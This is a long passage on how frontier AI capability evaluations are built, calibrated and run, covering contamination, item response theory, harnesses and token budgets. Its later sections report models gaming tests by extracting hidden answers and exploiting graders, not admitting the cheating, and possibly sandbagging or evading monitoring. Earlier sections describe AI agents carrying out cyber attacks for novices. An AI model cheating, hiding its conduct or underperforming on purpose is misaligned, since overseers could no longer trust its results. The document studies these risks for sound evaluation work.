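One success shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would deal with a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't rank models cleanly and that a later team could not reproduce the conditions. They see these evaluations as an early warning to use alongside benchmarks. They told Apple about their findings four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions.

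### Whether tests overstate or understate the danger

Overfitting may cause tests to overstate danger, and held-out tasks may not fully prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues note that training increasingly resembles benchmarks, so a model may practise on tasks very close to the hidden ones. Tests may also overstate danger because real work is less tidy than test tasks.

The biology trial supports this view. It used models chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet they did not clearly help novices finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

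Cyber tests provide similar evidence. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks but completed the simulated company attack in only 30% of attempts. *CyScenarioBench*, from the cyber evaluation company Irregular, reports that models commonly handle individual tasks well but fail to put them in sequence. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk, but this evidence suggests that they overestimate it, because if a model can't link the steps, it is less dangerous than its scores on them imply.

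Tests may understate danger because they limit the time and money a model can use. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what the models can do. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Agents can also fail because of problems that an attacker would easily fix, such as a web page that asks them to prove they are human.

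The strongest evidence of understatement comes from two studies by the research organisation RAND. In a trial for AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had access to AI, between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Most of the benefits were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Refusals hindered half of the people who had AI.

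Four weeks after publishing that trial, RAND published a retest with very different results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running newer models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

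The retest used newer models and had the agent do the work itself instead of advising a person, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The operators were researchers rather than novices, and the targets did not defend themselves. Even so, anyone who had relied on the trial to judge what an unskilled attacker could do in mid-2026 would have badly underestimated the danger to unpatched systems.

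An agent can carry out every step of a cyber attack, so tests of people using chatbots now understate what a novice could do against an undefended target. How far this extends to defended targets is unknown. In biology, somebody still has to handle the cells, and the trial suggests that question sets overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a novice do so. That evidence is more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Testers in both fields need to keep checking which steps in their threat models still require a skilled person.

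## Keeping the tests current without losing comparability

Capability tests become less useful over time as models learn to solve nearly every task, answers leak into training data, and testers discover mistakes in tasks they had trusted. Testers can replace these tasks, but they may then be unable to compare this quarter's model with the last one, as happened with Models A and B above.

### How tests wear out

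The hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians, has little room left to measure improvement. This part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist several days. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 solved one of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems (2%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, although connection errors affected eight of the 48. GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%), as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's newest model. Only 41 unpublished problems remained by then, so Astra probably missed just one. A future model, however capable, can't beat it by more than that one problem.

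But the problems had changed in between. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If right answers to those 19 could not have received credit, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it solved about 60% of the sound problems. Tier 4 did saturate, but the climb in 2026 was probably less steep than the raw scores suggest.

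*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that correcting the benchmark's answer key raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact. That is good news for a league table, but if a regulator had set a danger threshold of 50%, a model could cross it solely because of the correction.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores without raising ability. Suppose a model can break into half of a tester's fifty servers without help, but it has also learned published solutions to fifteen of them. It will solve those fifteen and about half of the other thirty-five, for a score of roughly 65%, and the tester can't tell from the score alone that it is inflated. Costa logs contamination findings, corrections and replaced versions across several benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general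 knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software.

### Hiding, refreshing and generating tasks

The usual defence against contamination is to hide the tasks, but it is hard to tell whether this has worked. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the withheld ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about this model, but a comparison in which a 30-point gap could be due to chance would also miss a sizeable leak.

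Keeping tasks secret also makes their mistakes harder to find. Most of the errors in Tier 4 remained for nearly a year, perhaps because so few people could read the problems.

Testers can instead keep writing tasks from material that is newer than the model. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen the flaws in the original version, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the second version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

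Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, a tester could run an older model whose training data end before the flaws in either version became public. Both versions would be new to that model, so a gap between its scores would reflect a difference in difficulty. The model would have to be good enough to solve some of the tasks, though, and such a model may be hard to find. The same uncertainty returns every quarter, because flaws discovered between June and August may be harder to exploit than those discovered between September and November.

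Unsolved problems protect better against leaks because nobody has the answers. In August 2026 Epoch AI asked a mathematician to pick his favourite open problems associated with Paul Erdős, and he chose 68, a selection Epoch AI calls highly subjective. Such a test can reveal an extraordinary ability, but nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are, and once a solution is public the problem is no longer a fair test for the next model. Checking the answers can also be slow. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes another mathematics test for which paid experts met for two days to grade AI-written proofs, and some answers were borderline passes.

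A program can also write the tasks. For the hacking test, it might choose a flaw, a login page and a secret string at random each time, so that a memorised answer would be useless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends generating tasks at the moment of the test, along with monthly refreshes and strict control of access to hidden sets. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, under human direction.) It presents the idea as promising but doesn't report a trial. One weakness is that a model can learn the generator's patterns. If the program always draws on the same twenty kinds of flaw, a developer can train on thousands of generated servers and produce a model that is excellent at those twenty. A bug in the generator could also spoil every task at once.

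### Separating difficulty from ability

With any of these methods, one quarter's tasks may be harder than the last quarter's. The tester therefore needs to estimate how hard each task is separately from how able each model is. Item response theory does this with a formula like the Epoch index's, but for single tasks, or "items", instead of whole benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. As on the Epoch scale, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit better succeeds 82% of the time if a = 1.5 but 62% of the time if a = 0.5, so a tester learns less about a model's ability from a success on the task with the lower discrimination.

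The tester fits these values to the results of many models, much as Epoch AI does. Once she has a and b for each task, she can hold them fixed and estimate θ for a new model from its successes and failures, even if it takes only some of the tasks.

The formula also shows how much a task contributes to the estimate. This quantity is called item information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1.5 and P = 0.5, the task's information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56. Once a model solves the task 98% of the time, its information falls to 2.25 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires a total of 25, which takes about 45 tasks at P = 0.5 and almost 570 at P = 0.98. The tester can drop saturated tasks from the test of a leading model and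 lose almost no information. Tasks that are far too hard are just as uninformative, since P = 0.02 gives the same result as P = 0.98.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next task

An adaptive test uses item information to choose tasks during the test, much as some language exams get harder after each correct answer. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this method to safety benchmarks. The method repeatedly selects the unused task with the most information at the current estimate of the model's ability, records whether the model solves it, and updates the estimate.

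Suppose the model's current ability estimate is θ = 0 and three tasks remain. The first has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, so its Fisher information is 0.56. The second has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, so its information is 0.06. The third has a discrimination of 1.5 but a difficulty of 2.6, so the model would almost certainly fail it, and its information is 0.04. The program chooses the first task. If the model solves it, the ability estimate rises and the program looks for a harder task.

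Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how well adaptive testing works for language models, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training, comparing adaptive tests with random selections of questions.

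The validity check used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same skill. With ten questions, the predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places when the questions were chosen at random and 10.1 when they were chosen adaptively. With 500 questions, the gap narrowed to 9.1 places against 8.3. Adaptive tests also gave steadier results: at 100 questions, the measure of how much scores varied from one test to the next was 19.8 for random selection and 6.1 for adaptive. On MMLU, adaptive testing was both more valid and steadier than random selection with a fiftieth of the questions.

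Most of the method's gain in validity came from scoring by ability instead of percentage correct, and most of its gain in steadiness came from choosing the questions adaptively. The method also avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because they usually do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. In a session of 100 questions on MMLU, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test.

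Adaptive testing also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's percentage score did not improve during the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept rising. The harder questions still provided some information about the model's ability that was lost in the average.

How much of this carries over to frontier testing is uncertain. Hofmann and colleagues studied fairly small models during their initial training, on ordinary question sets. They also point out that the method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the calibration models could solve. This limit matters most at the frontier, because a much better new model will quickly reach those questions, and the test then can't measure how far it is above the old models. The tester has to recalibrate with new results, which she can get only by testing the new model.

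Calibration also needs many models. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the estimated difficulties and rankings unstable. A body that tests ten closely related frontier models will find calibration harder than Hofmann and colleagues did with 102. The approach is nevertheless already in official use. Costa reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, combined item response theory with fixed software and token budgets when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

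Long agent tasks offer the largest savings because each one costs so much to run, but an adaptive program has few to choose from. AISI, for example, has two simulated networks. Adaptive programs can also reuse the same tasks too often. In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, every session on a given benchmark began with the same question. A developer that noticed this could learn the most-used tasks first, so a testing body would have to choose at random among several equally informative tasks.

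### Linking an old test to a new one

When a tester calibrates a new set of tasks, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. She might set it at the average ability of the models she tested that quarter. If those models are better than last quarter's, zero represents a higher ability, and every unchanged task looks easier. Linking corrects for this by using anchor tasks, which appear in both versions of the test. The thirty servers that both Model A and Model B were tested on could be the anchors.

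Suppose five anchors have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. The tasks haven't changed, so the new scale must read 0.8 lower than the old one, and the tester adds 0.8 to every new score. A model that scores 0.9 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.7 on the old one. If the danger threshold was 1.5 on the old scale, this model is over it, although comparing 0.9 directly with 1.5 would wrongly place it below.

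This stops working if the anchors leak. The last column below shows the result if developers' models have learned the answers to anchors D and E, which makes each anchor look one unit easier than it is.

| Anchor task | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty if D and E leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
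| E | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The correction grows from 0.8 to 1.2, so every model's score is 0.4 too high, even if the model never saw the leaked answers. The tester can spot the fault here because three anchors have moved by 0.8 and two by 1.8. She would drop D and E and recalculate. If all five had leaked to the same extent, they would have moved together and she would not have noticed. Anchors therefore need stricter protection than other tasks, but they are harder to protect because they stay in use the longest.

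Adding a constant also assumes that the two scales have equal units, and Costa found a case in which they apparently didn't. METR, one of the evaluators working with OpenAI, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In 2026 METR moved from version 1.0 of its tasks to version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems that had results on both, using a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps represent equal ratios. The slope between the two sets of results would have been 1 if the new version had only shifted the scale, but he estimated 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a model with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Joining the two series by adding a constant would make some of this stretching look like faster progress.

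Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 31 shared systems for this pair of tests, and 23 for MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. Both figures depend on the additional systems being about as scattered as the existing ones.

Linking also becomes unreliable when models have different strengths. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links benchmarks through shared models instead of shared tasks. It placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. To stop the scale from drifting between calculations, Epoch AI fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The results predicted most scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and worse on a test involving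 images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

If a testing body's anchors are mostly programming tasks, and most of the models it tests in a quarter happen to be strong at programming, the anchors will look easier relative to the other tasks, and the correction will be too large for the other models. Adding more programming anchors won't help. The body needs anchors spread across skills, or a separate scale for each danger, which a regulator would also want if it cares about cyber attack and biology separately. Hofmann and colleagues also got better results with a scale for each benchmark than with one scale for all six.

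Even a well-linked scale is noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports simulations in which the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A sudden jump on a linked scale is therefore a good reason to run more tests before concluding that progress has sped up.

### A quarterly refresh

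A body that revised its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, could start by deciding which tasks to retire. A natural rule is to retire a task when it provides less than a tenth of its maximum information, which happens when a model solves it more than about 97% of the time. This has to be true for every model about which the body still has a decision to make. Suppose the danger line is at 1.5 and the leading model is at 4. A task with difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1.5 is saturated for the leader, which solves it 98% of the time, but is ideal for deciding whether a smaller model has reached the line. The body should drop the task from the leader's test and keep it in the bank.

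Testers should retire leaked tasks altogether. Signs of a leak include an anchor task (one reused across versions of the test) becoming easier while similar tasks do not, and a model scoring much higher on old tasks than on new ones of known difficulty.

New tasks then need an overlap period, in which the body runs the old and new versions of the test on the same models before the new version counts. Costa's figures suggest a panel of about thirty models. He recommends including open-weight models because the tester can keep copies and rerun them years later. The panel should include weak and strong models from several developers. The best open-weight models trail the leaders, so the body will also need recent closed models to check the top of the scale.

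Using more anchors also makes the correction more accurate. If an anchor's apparent difficulty varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the correction is about 0.22 with five anchors (0.5 divided by √5) and about 0.09 with thirty. These errors accumulate if the body links each quarter only to the one before. After twelve quarters, thirty anchors per link would leave an error of about 0.3, enough to turn a 50% chance of solving a typical task into 61%. The body can limit this drift by keeping some well-guarded anchors for years and linking each new version directly to the original.

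Some errors need correcting before the end of the quarter. In January 2026 Epoch AI found problems with two Tier 4 tasks. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade stored answers, and five model configurations gained credit. The other had an incorrect problem statement, so it needed new answers. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10%, which saved money but made the results slightly less consistent. A body whose scores have legal consequences should rerun every model whose classification could change. It could also use the strongest models to look for mistakes before a task goes live and have people check what they flag, as Epoch AI did in its later review.

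Finally, each score needs a version number and a public log of what changed. Epoch AI's log for the old FrontierMath records changes to how the test is run as well as to the problems. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens, labelled the new version 1.1.0 and reran a selection of recent strong models. Six days later, version 1.1.1 began accepting runs in which up to 2% of the attempts had failed for technical reasons. An outsider comparing a score from July 2025 with one from 2026 can see from the log that the models had different token budgets, so the difference in scores may not be due to ability alone. A testing body can publish the same kind of log without revealing any hidden tasks.

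## Running the model so that the score shows what it can do

A score belongs to the model together with its harness, tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget. Costa writes this as an equation, which in simplified form is:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

Here h stands for one version of a benchmark, the protocol covers the prompts and the harness, and the judge is the person or system that marks the answers. To compare two models, a tester holds the protocol, budget and judge fixed. To find the most one model can do, the tester keeps improving the protocol and raising the budget until the score stops rising.

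### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026 the nonprofit that runs the benchmark published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The model played the same games with both harnesses, but it could remember more with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when a conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

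| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored far higher on the Provider Adapter harness than it did at any effort level on the Standard one, and for less money. ARC Prize makes a single run for each figure, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so readers have to take the budget from the reported costs.

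ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores. Many people instead compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how this comparison spread and admits that TNW's own coverage made it too. On the Standard harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is enormous but well short of the 92 points in the headlines.

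OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed the same pattern.

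### Preparing the model and the harness

Elicitation starts with choosing a version of the model that will attempt the tasks rather than refuse them. Suppose a model refuses to attack 20 of the tester's 50 servers and breaks into 18 of the 30 it attacks. Its score is 36%, but nobody knows how many of the other 20 it could have broken into. The tester can't assume that it would have broken into 60% of those too, since they may be harder.

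Testers therefore ask developers for a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. In some of its cyber tests, AISI switches off the developers' filters and gives the model access to the open internet, as a capable attacker would have. The score measures the model's underlying ability, which may greatly exceed what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

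The tester then builds a harness and improves it on practice tasks. If the model keeps retrying the same passwords, for example, she might add a file where it can record the ones it has tried. How much this work helps varies, and *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks a better-engineered agent would solve.

The practice tasks have to be separate from the test tasks, because a harness can end up containing the solution. The Decoder reports that in one experiment on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score evidently came mostly from the skill of the people who built the harness. A file for passwords is less of a concern, since it would help on any server.

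Before the real run, the tester should check that the model is working properly. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it first reproduced the developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in the set-up. However, matching a score on science questions does little to validate a harness for long agent tasks. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, harness and token budgets.

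### Setting the budget

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that lacks the skill to carry it out. To find out how often this happens, AISI and Irregular ran recent models with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at 50 million, the average attempt cost about $10.

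In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If raising it from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 4 points, raising it from 25 million to 50 million also adds about 4, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. Evaluations with large budgets therefore quickly become expensive when the tester has to run many tasks several times each.

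A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that agents need roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. If a regulator had set its danger threshold at 8 hours, these models would have crossed it with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

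The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models generally make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A body that fixes its token budget to keep scores comparable may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

Larger inference budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares scores on five benchmarks at their usual budgets with scores at much larger budgets, averaged over six models.

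| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
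| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Software tasks can need many tokens, even though the two software benchmarks showed only small gains. Their usual budgets were already large, and AISI found an improvement of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better example of a test on which more computing barely helps, since it gained little even when its budget rose more than 600-fold.

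A tester can check whether a budget is large enough by looking at the end of the curve:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. Suppose a model solves 58% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million. The gain is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the tester should report 60% as a lower bound. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Even a plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. If the harness keeps discarding what the model has learned, as the Standard harness did with Sol, extra tokens may help little even if the model is capable of more.

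Irregular has suggested choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example:

| Average cost per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 | $40 |
| $10 | 40 | $25 |
| $40 | 50 | $80 |

AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, here $25, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. This helps estimate what an attack would cost a small gang. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because the ten extra successes at the highest budget may be on the most dangerous tasks, and a criminal who expects to steal millions would pay $80.

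The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A model that breaks into a server on 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but one who is locked out after the first failure has only a 10% chance. The tester should report both figures and say which one fits the threat.

Testers also have to decide whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model try repeatedly raised its success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can see whether a file has opened. Immediate feedback would often be unrealistic in biology, where a novice might not discover a mistake for weeks.

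### Reading the transcripts and rerunning

After the run, the tester reads the transcripts, which log what the model wrote and did during each attempt. She looks for failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crashed server or a missing tool, then fixes the fault and runs the test again. If the model lost track of its own work, she can improve the harness on practice tasks before rerunning.

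Reruns can inflate scores if the tester repeats only the failures. A model that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 75% of the time if every failure got a second chance. When a fault could have affected any attempt, the tester should rerun every attempt by every model in the comparison.

Transcripts can also reveal that a model succeeded by cheating. CAISI searched its old logs with a tool based on a language model and found agents that had used leaked solutions and others that had gamed the grading program. People then confirmed each case. CAISI recommends such tools because spot checks can miss rare behaviour and nobody has time to read every transcript. Asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute, since every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it and the models did not reliably admit it afterwards.

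Cheating ruined METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol, for instance, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness.

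| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first and last depend almost entirely on the scoring rule, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

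A simplified example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 73% of 4-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. A logistic curve through these points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at 8 hours. If counting cheating as success raises only the 16-hour figure, to 62%, the curve is much flatter and crosses 50% at about 60 hours, although the longest task in the test was 16 hours.

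Neither rule gives the model's true ability. Sol may have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating, so counting every task it cheated on as a failure can understate its skill. Counting those tasks as successes credits it with software work it never did, although finding a way around the test may be evidence of hacking skill. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

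The better remedy is to repair the tasks and run them again. CAISI suggests closing the loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing for each benchmark on what agents may use. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate it found for Sol depends partly on the set-up.

### When the model recognises the test

Good harnesses and large budgets bring out a model's full ability only if the model is trying. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may carry on as usual, but it could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could lead a tester to mistake a dangerous model for a weak one.

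The public evidence for awareness is stronger than the evidence for sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not report that it held back. A model that cheats to raise its score is probably not trying to lower it, at least on those tasks. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that as of January 2026, before the release of Sol or Astra, AISI had not yet found evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

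To check whether a model is holding back, testers can look for inconsistent results, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones of the same kind, or one that does worse in the test than in ordinary use. They can also compare its score with the score its other benchmark results predict. If the developer allows it, they can train the model briefly on practice tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little practice should explain. OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, where an intention to hold back might appear.

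If these checks find no underperformance, that is reassuring but not conclusive. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a model could plan to underperform without saying so. Even if a tester examines 300 independent runs and finds no underperformance, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no cases in 300 runs about 5% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise every case.

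METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't settle whether it has through a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

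### A common harness or the developer's best

Suppose a testing body runs two models on the fifty servers, first with a common harness and then with the harness each developer built for its own model. The body treats 40 successes as dangerous.

| | Common harness | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Model D | 26 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

Model C looks more capable on the common harness, and neither model reaches the danger line. With the developers' own harnesses, Model D is well ahead and crosses the line. If customers get Model D's harness as part of the product, an attacker can get it too, so the body would be wrong to clear Model D based on its score of 26 on the common harness.

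The case for a common harness is that it lets the body attribute score differences to the models instead of to the engineers who worked on them. ARC Prize argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface, and its human testers had no scratch pad or programming tools either. CAISI relied on fixed software and token budgets to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Without such controls, a body couldn't compare this quarter's scores with last quarter's.

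But a shared harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning lowers their scores more than those of a model trained to write everything in its notes. A harness that suits today's models may also work poorly for next year's. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models under the settings that customers use.

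ARC Prize's reasons for using a minimal harness are also weaker in safety testing. Whether a model is generally intelligent may depend on what it can do without help, but an attacker will use any help available. Even the developer's best harness therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody else may build a better one after release.

Developers' harnesses have their own drawbacks. A rich company can spend months on a harness while a start-up has a week, and a developer may have tuned its harness to tasks like those in the test. A developer that wants its model to score below a danger line also has little reason to hand over its best harness. The body should therefore check the developer's harness on fresh tasks, try to improve it, and use the highest score it can reproduce.

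A programme may need to report both scores: the common-harness score for comparing developers and tracking progress over time, and the best score for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. ARC Prize has begun to publish both kinds, with the harness labelled. Programmes should also report the budget for each score, preferably by plotting score against budget. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* accepts that assessments should disclose the harness, elicitation methods and resources.

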